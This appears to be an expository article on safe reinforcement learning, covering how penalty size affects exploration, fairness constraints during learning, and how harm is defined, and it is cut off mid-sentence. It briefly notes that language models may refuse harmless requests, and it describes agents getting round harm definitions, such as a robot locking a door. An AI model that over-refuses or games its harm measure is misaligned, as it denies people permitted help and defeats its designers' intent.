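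An agent that has adopted the shortcut can also abandon it after an accident. Suppose its estimate for the shortcut is close to 10. One accident at a penalty of 30 lowers the estimate to 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6, which is still higher than the estimate for the safe route. At a penalty of 300, the estimate falls to −21, and the agent needs 18 successes to recover. With ε fixed at 0.1, it uses the shortcut for roughly 100 episodes until the next accident, then avoids it for about 360. Even with average luck, it therefore spends most of its time on the worse route. If ε has shrunk by the time of the accident, the agent probably never returns to the shortcut.

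A large penalty combined with a high learning rate causes this relapse. At a learning rate of 0.01, the same accident lowers the estimate only from 10 to 6.9, and the agent keeps using the shortcut.

Larger agents use a neural network to compute the estimates for all routes from shared parameters, instead of storing each estimate separately. An accident in one alley can therefore lower the estimates for other alleys that look similar. This can keep the agent from repeating the mistake in those alleys, but it can also make it avoid safe ones. Language models may refuse harmless requests (over-refusal) partly for this reason.

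In 2016, Lipton and colleagues introduced intrinsic fear, a method that deliberately spreads a penalty to the states leading up to a danger. According to *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023), a second model learns to predict the probability of the agent reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The training program multiplies this probability by a weight, the fear factor, and subtracts the result from the value the agent is learning. With a fear factor of 40, a predicted risk of 5% lowers that value by 2. The agent learns to avoid the approaches to a danger as well as the danger itself, which should reduce accidents but also discourages anything useful nearby. Nangue Tasse and colleagues count the method among those that give up some optimality.

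### Why a larger penalty can leave the best policy unchanged

A theorem from control theory seems to contradict the complaint about large penalties. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that some finite penalty is always enough to make the best policy safe, and that larger penalties do not harm optimality. They assume deterministic systems, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result.

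Their proof divides the states in two. The viability kernel contains every state from which the agent can still avoid failure for ever. A car that is too close to a wall to brake has not crashed yet, but it is already outside the kernel. If failure follows within T steps from any such doomed state, the value of a doomed state is at most

R · (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) − p · γᵀ

where R is the largest reward per step available before the failure and p is the penalty. Raising p pushes this figure down without limit, until every step out of the kernel is worth less than staying inside. From then on the best policy never leaves the kernel and never incurs the penalty. Raising p further changes nothing for an agent that starts inside.

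The required penalty can still be very large because of the factor γᵀ. Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot on a shelf with a badly designed reward. The robot loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but earns 1 per unit of time while it falls off the near end. With the shelf length, speed and discounting from their plots, their formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time and about 39 if it takes three. A slower failure needs a bigger penalty because the penalty comes later and is discounted more. Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earliest sign of an unavoidable failure, such as going over the ledge, rather than the crash.

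The task reward matters just as much. Another of their examples is a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If the satellite earns 1 at the target orbit and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above 0 for failure is enough. If it is rewarded for being at about the right height, whatever its speed, some states from which failure is unavoidable earn high reward, and the penalty has to reach 111. With a reward that subtracts for high speed and for thrust, the penalty has to reach 136. A designer who worries about large penalties may do better to examine the task reward first.

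None of this shows how an agent finds the best policy. Massiani and colleagues computed the satellite's values by value iteration, which uses the full model and repeatedly updates every state, so the example requires no exploration. They warn that an arbitrarily large penalty may lead to poor exploration in practice, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

Massiani and colleagues also define optimality strictly, as the best policy among those that never fail. In the shortcut example, that policy takes the safe route, and a penalty above 490 produces it. A designer who tolerates one accident in a hundred trips would consider that a loss. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this example, which involves chance. They add that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

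### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues look for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy as safe as possible whatever the task rewards are. They allow for chance, so a safe policy in their sense is one that minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state. They call their answer the Minmax penalty, and write it as the reward that the agent should receive on entering such a state:

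min{R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) · D/C}

R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest task rewards per step. The diameter, D, is the largest expected number of steps to reach an end state among policies that are certain to reach one. The controllability, C, measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. Each pair of policies has a state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest of these differences across all pairs. C is 1 when choices fully determine the outcome and 0 when they make no difference.

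One example is a chain-walk with four states. From the start, action a₁ leads towards the goal in two steps, and action a₂ leads straight to an unsafe state. Every step gives a reward of −1. If entering the unsafe state also gives only −1, the agent chooses to go there because the route is shorter. If transitions are deterministic, D is 2 and C is 1, so the formula gives a penalty of −2, and the agent heads for the goal under any penalty larger than 2 in magnitude.

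Now let chance swap the effects of the two actions with probability p, and let the last step to the goal fail with the same probability, so that the agent has to repeat it. C falls to 1 − 2p, while D stays at 2 for p up to 0.5. The formula then asks for more than this particular task needs:

| Probability p | Penalty from the formula | Smallest penalty that works in this task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
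| 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.11 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2.33 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 2.67 |

The last column comes from comparing the expected returns of the two actions. For example, with p = 0.25 and a penalty of 3, a₁ has an expected return of −2.5 and a₂ has one of −2.83, so the agent already prefers the safer action.

Under part (i) of the 2023 theorem, any penalty larger than the formula's makes the best policy safe, whatever the task rewards. Under part (ii), any smaller penalty makes it unsafe, again whatever the task rewards. The chain-walk is a counterexample to part (ii), as is any task that already favours the safe route. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 5 and outcomes are deterministic, the formula gives a penalty of 12. But the agent heads for the goal even at a penalty of 1, because its total reward is −1 + 5 = 4 that way and −1 the other way.

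In *ROSARL*, a later version presented as a conference poster, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) replace the exact threshold with two bounds. They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that works regardless of the task rewards, and place it between these bounds. They add that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does so efficiently in large environments. A designer who uses the 2023 formula should treat the result as a cautious figure, which is a drawback if larger penalties slow learning.

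### How larger penalties slowed learning

The evidence that penalties suppress useful exploration comes from a small grid with a goal, a patch of lava and a wall. The agent receives 1 at the goal and loses 0.1 per step, and with probability 0.25 a random action replaces the one it chose. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained Q-learning agents for 10,000 episodes, with ε and the learning rate both at 0.1, and averaged the results over 70 runs. They varied the reward for entering the lava from −5 to 0 and recorded the failure rate, the episode length and the number of steps before learning settled. Agents took longer to learn when the penalty was larger, and those trained with small penalties ended their episodes early by entering the lava.

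The lava experiment doesn't conflict with the theorem of Massiani and colleagues, because the experiment is about how long an agent takes to reach a policy and the theorem is about which policy it should end up with. The shortcut example shows how both can hold in the same environment. Its best policy is the same at penalties of 30 and 300, but an unlucky agent finds it later at 300.

The extra time may not come from suppressed exploration. Larger penalties take longer to learn even when the agent visits every state equally often. At a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate that starts at 0 needs 44 visits to come within 0.01 of −1 and 59 to come within 0.01 of −5. The 2024 poster also reports longer learning times for large penalties in the chain-walk, where the 2023 paper used value iteration. Value iteration involves no exploration, so the slowdown there must have another cause. In the lava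 grid, the safe policy may also be harder to learn because its route is longer.

In Nangue Tasse and colleagues' algorithm, the agent tracks its lowest and highest value estimates and uses the difference as its penalty, so designers don't have to compute the formula. The estimates start at 0, so the penalty is small at first and grows with experience. In the lava grid, it grew larger when slips were more frequent. In a newer paper, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) keep this rule and point out that it adds no settings for the designer to tune.

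Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested the rule on a simulated robot that steers around obstacles to a goal, in a version where any collision ends the episode. They compared it with an ordinary learning algorithm and two constrained ones, over ten runs each. The three comparison agents earned high returns but still collided often. The agent with the learned penalty collided far less and still reached goals, although its returns were lower. The researchers attribute the lower returns to a task reward given for every movement towards the goal, and acknowledge that their method makes agents very averse to risk. The result counts against the idea that a strong penalty generally stops an agent from acting, but it doesn't show whether the agent missed faster routes that were equally safe.

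### When a penalty helps the search

Penalties can also reduce useless exploration. Suppose a drone can leave a junction in ten directions, nine of which lead to a crash, and all its estimates start at 0. If a crash gives a reward of 0, a failed direction has the same estimate as an untried one, so a greedy drone that breaks ties at random will crash nine times on average before it finds the safe direction. With any penalty, whether 1 or 1,000, the estimate for a failed direction falls below those for untried ones. The drone then tries a new direction each time and crashes 4.5 times on average.

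How much penalties suppress exploration depends on the agent's starting estimates. Zero is an optimistic estimate when most results are negative. The lava agents also started from 0 and lost reward on every step, so actions they had tried tended to look worse than actions they had not. This may have reduced some of the suppression that critics predict.

A more optimistic starting estimate protects the agent further, up to a point. If the estimate for the shortcut starts at 20 instead of 0, an accident on the first trip at a penalty of 30 lowers it only to 15, and the agent keeps taking the shortcut. At a penalty of 300, the estimate falls to −12, and recovery takes 15 successes, or about 300 episodes, compared with 400 before. The estimate would have to start at about 39 for the agent to take the shortcut again straight after that accident, but an agent that optimistic would also return to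 a route that really is deadly.

The agent can also learn from trips it did not choose, because Q-learning can use off-policy data, meaning records of what other agents or human drivers did. After an accident with a penalty of 300, records of 20 successful trips would repair the estimate without any new trips. The records have to contain successes, though. If an agent keeps replaying one accident and seven successes from its own memory, its estimate will settle near their average of −28.75.

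Gradual tightening means training with a low penalty first and raising it later. An agent that has an accident on its first trip adopts the shortcut after about 200 episodes if the penalty stays at 30 until then. The designer can then raise the penalty to 300 and lower the learning rate, so that the next accident doesn't make the agent abandon the shortcut again. Lagrange multipliers can have a similar effect, since the penalty weight rises only while the average cost exceeds its limit. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) adjusts such a weight during training and normally caps it. The paper reports that removing the cap did not greatly reduce performance, which suggests that an adjustable weight seldom grows large enough to do much damage.

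If the penalty starts low, the agent causes more harm early in training and can learn a habit that the final penalty would rule out. An agent trained at a penalty of 30, for example, will have adopted the shortcut, which is no longer worth taking at the final penalty of 600.

### Keeping the agent away from accidents by other means

If large penalties discourage exploration, designers can block dangerous actions instead of penalizing them. Pham and colleagues train a separate network to set limits on the agent's movement in each state. When the policy proposes an action outside those limits, the program executes the nearest permitted action.

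The network learns the limits from two kinds of examples. Positive examples are actions from which the agent can still recover, such as braking in time, and negative examples are actions after which failure is certain, such as accelerating when it is too late to brake. Training pushes the limits to allow every positive example and exclude every negative one. Many actions are hard to classify at first, so a second learning process starts from the doubtful situations and tries to recover from them.

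Pham and colleagues report that their agents earned higher rewards in fewer iterations on collision-avoidance tasks. This fits the idea that much of a penalised agent's exploration is worthless and that removing it speeds up learning. The result is weaker evidence about penalties themselves, because the method changes both which actions the agent can take and how it learns about danger. The method also doesn't eliminate harm during learning, since the network needs examples of failure and many of these come from the agents' own failures.

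Outside limits can also hinder learning. If the program replaces many different proposals with the same permitted action, they all earn the same reward, so the agent can't tell from the reward which proposal was better. Limits that are too tight can exclude the shortcut altogether. The agent then has no chance of correcting the mistake, whereas after a penalty it has at least a small one.

### Measuring discovery directly

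The experiments described so far don't show how often penalties keep agents from finding good behaviour, because their measures were designed for other questions. Steps to convergence, failure rates and final returns cannot distinguish an agent that tried the shortcut and rejected it from one that explored it too little to learn its value. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), a follow-up by Massiani and colleagues, has the same problem. It combines penalties with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied behaviour, and reports that the combination preserves safety and makes agents more resilient to disturbances. But resilience is a property of the finished policy and doesn't show what the agent explored during training. An agent that values having many safe actions available may also prefer open spaces to a narrow shortcut, even when the shortcut is acceptable.

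To test directly whether penalties suppress useful exploration, experimenters would train many agents at each of several penalties in an environment whose best policies they already know. They would count how many agents ever try the best route, how often each one returns to it after an accident, and how many end up using it. They would also need a comparison group that receives the same experience whatever the penalty, to separate suppressed exploration from the extra time agents take to learn larger numbers.

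Averages over all agents can hide the effect almost entirely. The shortcut example shows this when the penalty is 300, exploration shrinks, and the designer lowers the learning rate in time to prevent relapses. Nearly every agent that has an accident on its first trip then stops taking the shortcut for good, which lowers its return by 1.9 per episode. But only one agent in a hundred has such an accident, so the average return falls by about 0.02.

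## Fairness while learning and fairness of the result

When an agent's decisions affect people, an average can hide who bore the cost of its learning, just as it can hide the few agents that learned badly. Suppose a bank uses a learning agent to choose between loan applicants from two neighbourhoods, North and South, and the agent starts out knowing little about either. People who ask whether the agent is fair may be asking about any of these:

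- each decision: whether the agent ever favours a weaker applicant over a stronger one, even while it is still learning
- the finished policy: whether the trained agent lends to both neighbourhoods at similar rates, or misjudges them equally often
- the burden: whether one neighbourhood suffers more of the refusals and bad loans from which the agent learns

An agent can do well on one of these kinds of fairness and badly on another. If the bank makes all its trial loans in South, the finished policy may treat both neighbourhoods alike, but all the defaults during the trial happened in South. If the bank always decides by coin toss, it spreads the burden evenly and never favours a weaker applicant, but it never uses what it learns. And if South's applicants are more likely to repay on the whole, equal lending rates require the bank to favour some weaker applicants from North.

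### Never favour the worse option

In *Fairness in Learning*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) studied the fairness of each decision in a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among several options and its choices don't affect what happens later. An option might be a group of applicants who look alike to a bank. Under their rule, the agent may choose one option with a higher probability than another only if the first has a higher true average reward. The rule must hold in every round, with high probability. An agent that favours a worse option by mistake still breaks the rule.

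The best policy satisfies this rule easily, because it always picks the best option and can split ties evenly. The rule is harder to satisfy while the agent is still learning that policy. Joseph and colleagues' algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each option, a range that very probably contains its true average. If two intervals overlap, the options may be equally good, so the agent must choose them equally often.

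Overlapping confidence intervals can also force the agent to treat two options equally when their own intervals don't overlap. Suppose the intervals for loan repayment rates are 20–40% for group A, 35–55% for group B and 50–70% for group C. B may be no better than A, so the agent must give them equal chances. B may also be as good as C, so those two need equal chances too. The agent therefore has to choose A as often as C, even though it is confident that C is better.

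Joseph and colleagues prove that a fair agent choosing among k options may need on the order of k³ rounds before it does much better than chance, while an ordinary algorithm needs on the order of k. In their hard case, the options' averages rise in small steps from about a third to about two thirds. Telling neighbouring options apart takes on the order of k² observations of an option, and the fair agent has to observe all k options equally often. Leaving constants aside, ten options would take the fair agent 1,000 rounds and the ordinary algorithm 10.

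If the agent also sees details of each applicant, how much the fairness constraint slows learning depends on how those details predict repayment. The slowdown stays moderate when each detail raises or lowers expected repayment by a fixed amount. It can grow exponentially with the number of details when applicants repay only if they meet several conditions at once, such as having a college degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default.

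Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the rule to tasks in which decisions affect the future. Their agent must satisfy, in every state s and for all actions a and a′,

if Q\*(s, a) ≥ Q\*(s, a′), then P(a | s) ≥ P(a′ | s)

where P(a | s) is the probability that the agent chooses a, and Q\* is the long-term value of an action under the best policy. The agent may therefore never favour an action whose long-term value is lower. A rule based on immediate reward would forbid any short-term sacrifice. For instance, a firm that recruits from unfamiliar backgrounds may lose some productivity at first but end up with a stronger pool of applicants.

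The rule measures merit by the designer's reward. If a bank's reward is profit and late fees are profitable, the agent may favour applicants who tend to pay late. The rule also never requires the agent to favour the better option. Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could choose group A whenever A is better, choose at random whenever B is better, and still comply. They regard the rule as a minimum for a fair agent, which strengthens their finding that even meeting this minimum can greatly slow learning.

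### A billion steps to the end of a chain

Their example is a chain of n states with two actions. Going right moves the agent one state along, and going left takes it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. The agent can't know which until it gets there.

If the last state gives a reward of 0.5, left and right are equally good everywhere, and a fair agent must choose each half the time. If it gives 1, right is better. The agent can't tell which case it is in until it reaches the last state, so until then it must choose left or right with equal probability at every step. It reaches the last state only after n − 1 moves to the right in a row.

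Let T(m) be the average number of steps needed for m moves to the right in a row. The agent first needs m − 1 in a row and then takes one more step, which sends it back to the start half the time:

T(m) = T(m − 1) + 1 + ½ · T(m), so T(m) = 2 · (T(m − 1) + 1)

With T(0) = 0, this gives 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on, or 2ⁿ − 2 steps for a chain of n states:

| States in the chain | Average steps for a fair agent | Steps for an agent that always goes right |
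|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,022 | 9 |
| 20 | 1,048,574 | 19 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,822 | 29 |

In all that time the fair agent earns 0.5 per step, even if 1 per step is available at the end. The wait is longer when there are more actions. With three actions, only one of which leads onwards, reaching the end of a ten-state chain takes 29,523 steps on average. Jabbari and colleagues prove that no fair algorithm can avoid this growth, which is of order kⁿ for k actions, whereas the steps ordinary algorithms need grow only polynomially with n. Their theorem concerns how close the agent comes to the best policy and covers only very long chains (at least 84,100 states when γ is 0.9), but the waiting times in the table hold for any length.

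The chain is a worst case, because one wrong move undoes all the agent's progress. If going left moved the agent back by only one state, a fair agent would reach the end of a 30-state chain in 870 steps on average. The rule therefore slows the agent most in tasks where the reward lies at the end of a long sequence of moves that must all be right.

### Two relaxations of the rule

Jabbari and colleagues relaxed the rule in two ways. Approximate-choice fairness lets the agent choose a worse action more often than a better one, as long as the probabilities differ by at most α. With α = 0.1, the agent in the chain can go right 55% of the time and left 45%. It then needs about 75 million steps to reach the end of 30 states, instead of 1.07 billion. The number of steps still grows exponentially with n, because each extra state lowers the chance of an unbroken run by the same factor.

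Approximate-action fairness loosens the values instead. The agent must not favour an action that is worse by more than α, but it can choose freely among actions whose values are closer than that. Jabbari and colleagues give an algorithm for this version, Fair-E³, and prove that it comes close to the best policy in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states. It works as follows:

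1. In a state that it doesn't know well, the agent takes a series of uniformly random actions and records what happens.
2. After enough of these series, the agent has accurate estimates for the state and treats it as known.
3. From a known state, the agent computes one plan for reaching an unknown state quickly and another for earning a high reward. Both plans may use only actions whose estimated values are close to the best.
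4. The agent follows the exploring plan if it is likely enough to reach an unknown state, and otherwise the earning plan.

Fair-E³ can thus explore deliberately, but in known states it does so only through actions that are nearly as good as the best one.

The guarantee is of little practical use so far. The bound contains a factor of k raised to the power 1/(1 − γ), which for two actions is about 1,000 at γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99. For 30 states and two actions, with γ = 0.9 and both error margins at 0.1, the bound exceeds 10²⁹ steps, far more than the billion steps the exact rule takes in the chain. Jabbari and colleagues did not try to optimise the bound, and the algorithm may take far fewer steps in practice.

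They also argue that the exponential dependence on 1/(1 − γ) is unavoidable, but the proof appears to have a gap. It uses the same chain and assumes that the agent must still go left and right equally often. But the looser rule lets the agent favour going right, because that is never the worse action in either version of the chain. The claim may still be true, but it needs a further argument.

### Exploration without direction

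The exact rule does not reduce exploration. In the 30-state chain, a fair agent goes left more than 500 million times on average before it sees the last state. The rule does forbid directed exploration, in which an agent chooses an option more often because it knows less about it. Optimistic methods such as UCB explore this way, so they can choose an untested option over a known one that is better. Jabbari and colleagues note that this behaviour often violates fairness, which generally requires the agent to choose uniformly while it is uncertain. A greedy agent can also break the rule, because it favours the option with the highest estimate long before it has enough evidence.

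Too little exploration can also be unfair, because the learner may keep misjudging a group it has little data on. Suppose the bank knows that 80% of loans in North are repaid. In South the rate is 90%, but the bank has no records there. It makes three trial loans in South, then lends only where it estimates the repayment rate to be higher. There is a 27% chance that at least one of the three borrowers defaults. In that case the bank estimates South's rate at 67% or less and never lends there again.

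The bank corrects the opposite mistake as it keeps lending. If South's true repayment rate is 70% and the first three borrowers all repay, the bank continues to lend there, and later defaults lower its estimate. The two mistakes differ because the bank learns only from the loans it makes. In *A Multi-objective Framework For Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Cimpean, Jonker and colleagues (2023) make the same point about hiring, where an employer can evaluate the candidates it hires but not those it turns down.

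A bank that followed the exact rule would not abandon South after one default, because it would have to keep giving both neighbourhoods equal chances until it had enough evidence to tell them apart. Jabbari and colleagues count this as a benefit even of approximate-action fairness, since companies today are often much less certain about people from underrepresented groups. But the exact rule would also stop the bank from lending extra money in South for a year to make up for its missing records, unless South's borrowers proved better than North's. People who want institutions to learn about neglected groups quickly may therefore want exploration that the rule forbids.

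### Who bears the cost of exploration

In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues drew attention to systems that experiment on their users autonomously. They consider the ethical questions urgent because large populations depend on some of the infrastructure involved, such as transportation. They particularly worry that some people may bear too much of the downside of exploration and get too little of the benefit.

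In a law article, Joh (2025) makes the related argument that police departments adopting new surveillance algorithms are running uncontrolled experiments on human subjects without the ethical safeguards that apply to research. The tools often work poorly, and departments often adopt them in low-income communities of color. "Experiment" has a broader meaning here than in reinforcement learning, since an algorithm can be untested without exploring. But people subjected to an untested product are in much the same position as people subjected to an agent's random actions.

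*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) uses a hypothetical driving-directions app to show how one group's data can shift the burden onto another. Drivers must cross one of two bridges, and the app has to learn which is faster. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the remaining 5%, most can reach only the bottom bridge, and one in twenty can reach both. Only these last drivers, 0.25% of the total, have a choice.

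An optimistic algorithm sends the minority over whichever bridge it has less data on. When the whole population uses the app, the algorithm has plenty of data on the top bridge, so it sends the minority over the bottom one. If the minority used the app alone, most of the data would come from the bottom bridge, and the algorithm would send them over the top one. The majority's presence therefore makes the minority worse off when the top bridge is faster and better off when the bottom bridge is faster.

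Raghavan and colleagues prove that in the unlucky case the minority's total loss grows in proportion to √T over T drivers, while in the lucky case it stays below a constant. No algorithm can do well in both cases, because the two bridges differ so little that drivers' experience doesn't reliably show which is faster. More data can thus lead to worse decisions, even though a policy that is best for everyone exists. The harm in the example is small. With a million drivers, the bridges differ by 0.001 in average reward, and about 2,500 drivers have a choice, so even if all of them took the slower bridge, they would lose only about 2.5 in total. The theorem shows that another group's presence can do harm, but not that the harm is large in practice.

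Exploration also shifts burdens between individuals. Raghavan and colleagues describe it as a burden that future users impose on the current one, who would rather have the option that looks best now. A greedy algorithm always chooses that option, which spares current users, but it can settle permanently on a worse one, as the bank did. They prove that when the data are varied enough, a greedy algorithm nearly matches the best possible one and harm from the majority's presence almost disappears. In their model, users differ in small random ways, so every choice yields information about all the other options.

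This theorem does not help South, because the bank judged each neighbourhood separately and its loans in North carried no information about South. The theorem requires one shared formula that predicts rewards for everyone from their characteristics, and enough natural variation in those characteristics. A greedy bank would be safer if income and savings predicted repayment in the same way in both neighbourhoods. If they don't, someone has to bear the cost of learning how they predict repayment in South.

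The rule of Joseph and colleagues shares that burden evenly by giving all options that might be equally good the same number of trials. Learning then takes longer, so more people in total may receive a poor decision. A designer who wants to reduce the total burden may have to share it unevenly.

### Rides to court

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, let policymakers make such trade-offs openly. They ask which outcomes people prefer and then search for the policy that produces them, rather than setting a rule for each decision. Their example comes from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California. Some of its clients miss court dates because they have no way to get there, and a client who misses one may face an arrest warrant and weeks or months in jail. The office could pay for rides, but not for everyone.

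Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used records of 22,283 cases from 2017 to 2019 to examine the obvious plan, which is to offer rides where they raise attendance most per dollar. They assumed that rides cost $5 a mile and that everyone who got one would attend. Vietnamese clients tend to live further from the courthouse than white clients, so their rides cost more. With a budget of $80,000, the plan would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

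Someone who objects to this gap can include it in the objective. The utility of a policy is its expected social value, such as the share of clients who attend, minus a penalty for unequal spending:

U = E[r] − Σ λ\_g · |average spending on group g − average spending overall|

The sum runs over the groups, and the weight λ\_g sets how much a gap matters. The policy must also stay within the budget. A policymaker can make r more detailed, for example by giving extra value to clients who often meet the police, because an open warrant is more likely to lead to their being jailed. The penalty contains an absolute value, but a standard trick turns the problem into a linear program, which ordinary software can solve in a second or two for 1,000 types of client.

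An analyst could infer the weights from officials' choices between pairs of realistic outcomes. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues instead surveyed 136 Americans about a hypothetical county, half Black and half white, where Black residents live further from the courthouse. Participants saw how many people would avoid jail under different divisions of the rides and picked the division they preferred. The vast majority would accept somewhat fewer people avoiding jail if more rides went to Black clients. On average, both Democrats and Republicans wanted about half the rides to go to Black clients, but opinions varied widely within each party. The survey supports including equity in the objective but gives little guidance on the weight.

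The office also has to learn how much a ride helps each kind of client. The usual method is a randomised trial, which assigns rides at random, but it keeps spending money on clients whom rides turn out to help little. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues instead update their estimates after every client and solve the linear program again. They tested ε-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible set of estimates at random and acts as if it were true.

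The simulation, run 2,000 times, had 1,000 white and Vietnamese clients, each of whom could receive a ride, a transit voucher or nothing, with an average budget of $5 per client. UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy all lost much less utility during learning than the randomised trial. UCB and Thompson sampling also had better policies than the trial at every stage, while ε-greedy learned more slowly. A full-length trial eventually found a nearly ideal policy, but the clients in it fared much worse. Cutting the trial short reduced their losses but produced worse policies.

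The simulations also show what happened to the spending gap during learning. With λ = 0.004, narrowing one group's gap by a dollar is worth four extra appearances per 1,000 clients:

| Learning method | Average spent per Vietnamese client, no penalty | Average spent per Vietnamese client, λ = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | $1.64 | $2.79 |
| Thompson sampling | $2.81 | $3.79 |
| ε-greedy | $2.62 | $3.71 |

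The penalty raised spending on Vietnamese clients by about a dollar under every method, but these clients still received well below the $5 average. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe the penalty's weight as a mild preference for equality, and a larger weight should narrow the gap further. UCB left the largest gap even though it was one of the two best methods by overall utility, so a policymaker who looked only at overall utility would miss the disparity.

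Fairness slows learning much less here than in the chain. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues derive the same upper bounds on a randomised trial's required sample size with and without the equality penalty, although they caution that tighter bounds might reveal a difference. The agent can calculate spending per group exactly from known costs, so the penalty gives it nothing extra to learn. Jabbari and colleagues' rule depends on the true values of actions, which the agent doesn't know. A fairness requirement is therefore likely to slow learning much more if it depends on unknown quantities than if the agent can check it from its own records.

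The comparison is limited because giving one client a ride doesn't change which clients come next, so the court problem lacks the long-term effects that make the chain hard. The results also come from simulations based on real client data, not a field trial, and the researchers chose the weight themselves. They note that the law may forbid officials to use race or ethnicity in such decisions, and that discouraging judges from issuing warrants might keep more people out of jail than any ride program.

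People who believe in rules for each decision can also object that a client may lose a ride to improve a group average, or because the agent was testing a voucher. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues would reply that these rules involve unstated trade-offs of the same kind. In a simplified model with two groups of clients, they show that demanding equal error rates can produce a worse outcome by the policymaker's own standards. This is a good argument against adopting a rule without checking its effects, but it doesn't address the view that no gain elsewhere can justify favouring a weaker claim.

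### Fairness scores that depend on past decisions

Spending gaps and hiring rates describe many decisions together, so a reward for the latest decision alone can't express them. The linear program avoids the problem by choosing a whole policy at once. A reinforcement learning agent that receives its reward step by step needs a record of what it has done. Cimpean and colleagues calculate fairness rewards from such a record. For equal hiring rates, their score is

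F = −|share of women hired − share of men hired|

A score of 0 means perfect equality. Equal opportunity, another of their measures, compares hiring rates only among applicants who deserved the job, so it also requires knowing who deserved it. The researchers have this information in the simulations, but a real employer doesn't have it for the people it rejected.

Cimpean and colleagues use only a recent stretch of the record, because comparing every new applicant with all earlier ones would take too much computation. The length of that stretch can change which decision looks fair. Suppose the score is the hiring rate for women minus the rate for men, regardless of qualifications. An agent has recently hired three of five men and two of five women, for a score of −0.20, and the next applicant is a woman. Hiring her improves the score to −0.10, and rejecting her lowers it to −0.27. But if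 the longer record shows that the agent hired 50 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women, hiring her makes that score slightly worse and rejecting her makes it slightly better.

The agent therefore needs its record of past decisions as input. Otherwise, the same decision about the same applicant will seem to earn different rewards for no reason. The designer can add the record to the state, as defenders of a single reward suggest doing with counts of violations. If the reward depends on the full history, the record only needs to include how many men and women applied and how many of each were successful. If it depends only on recent decisions, the record also needs their order, because each new decision replaces the oldest.

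Cimpean and colleagues tested the approach in simulations of hiring and fraud detection. In the hiring task, applicants generated from Belgian population statistics arrived one by one, and the agent built a team of 20 or 100 people. They used a method that learns many policies, each balancing team quality and fairness differently, so that an employer could choose among them afterwards. Agents trained only for team quality were less fair, and agents trained only for fairness built weaker teams.

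The best policies came close to equality between groups, but treating similar individuals alike was harder. In one version with a team of 20, where foreign women made up only 5% of the applicants, individual fairness was slightly lower. The agent had learned to treat men and women equally without taking nationality into account. An employer who checked only the hiring rates of men and women could miss a problem that particularly affected foreign women.

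The fraud simulation showed the effect of the record's length more directly. An agent decided which credit card payments to check, and the fairness scores compared customers on two continents over the last 200 or the last 500 steps. The two lengths gave similar results when the agent learned to balance four objectives, but led to different policies when it was trained on one objective at a time. A designer who picks a length for convenience may therefore be making an ethical choice without noticing.

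Exploration complicates these scores further, because the record includes random decisions as well as deliberate ones. If an agent rejects several women while exploring, it may have to favour later female applicants to restore the balance, which doesn't help the women it rejected. The agent also can't measure its treatment of a group it rarely meets. Cimpean and colleagues therefore want exploration that covers all groups broadly, and suggest that designers train and evaluate policies in simulation before using them on real people.

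## What counts as harm, and how agents get round the definition

Harm is harder to measure than fairness. A program can compute a fairness score from a record of an agent's past hiring decisions, but every penalty and budget described so far depends on a harm detector, and someone has to decide what that detector should look for.

### A vase that would have broken anyway

A robot has to cross a room. A vase stands on the shortest path, and a child has just kicked a ball that will smash it three steps from now. The robot can drive straight through and break the vase itself, go round and leave the ball to break it, or go round and block the ball on the way.

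The designer can define harm as a listed event, as a bad outcome, as a loss compared with some baseline, or as something that the robot's choice caused. These definitions count the harm differently:

| Definition of harm | Drives through | Goes round | Blocks the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed event: the robot knocks over a vase | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad outcome: the vase ends up broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
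| Baseline: worse than at the start | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline: worse than if the robot had done nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual: the robot's choice caused the break | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Most people would probably say that the robot did harm by driving through but not by going round. Only the listed-event and causal definitions match this judgement, and whether the causal definition counts going round as harmless depends on a modelling choice described below.

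If harm is defined as a list of events, the robot is free to experiment with anything that isn't on the list, such as a lamp. Counting bad outcomes covers every way of breaking the vase, but it also penalizes the robot for what the child does. If the ball hits the vase while the robot is trying the longer route, the robot lowers its estimate of that route even though the route didn't cause the damage. The robot also has an incentive to learn how to stop children from playing. It might block a ball, which would be welcome, or lock the door, which would be less welcome.

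### Losses measured against a baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a penalty that would cover lamps and vases without naming either. At each step the agent receives

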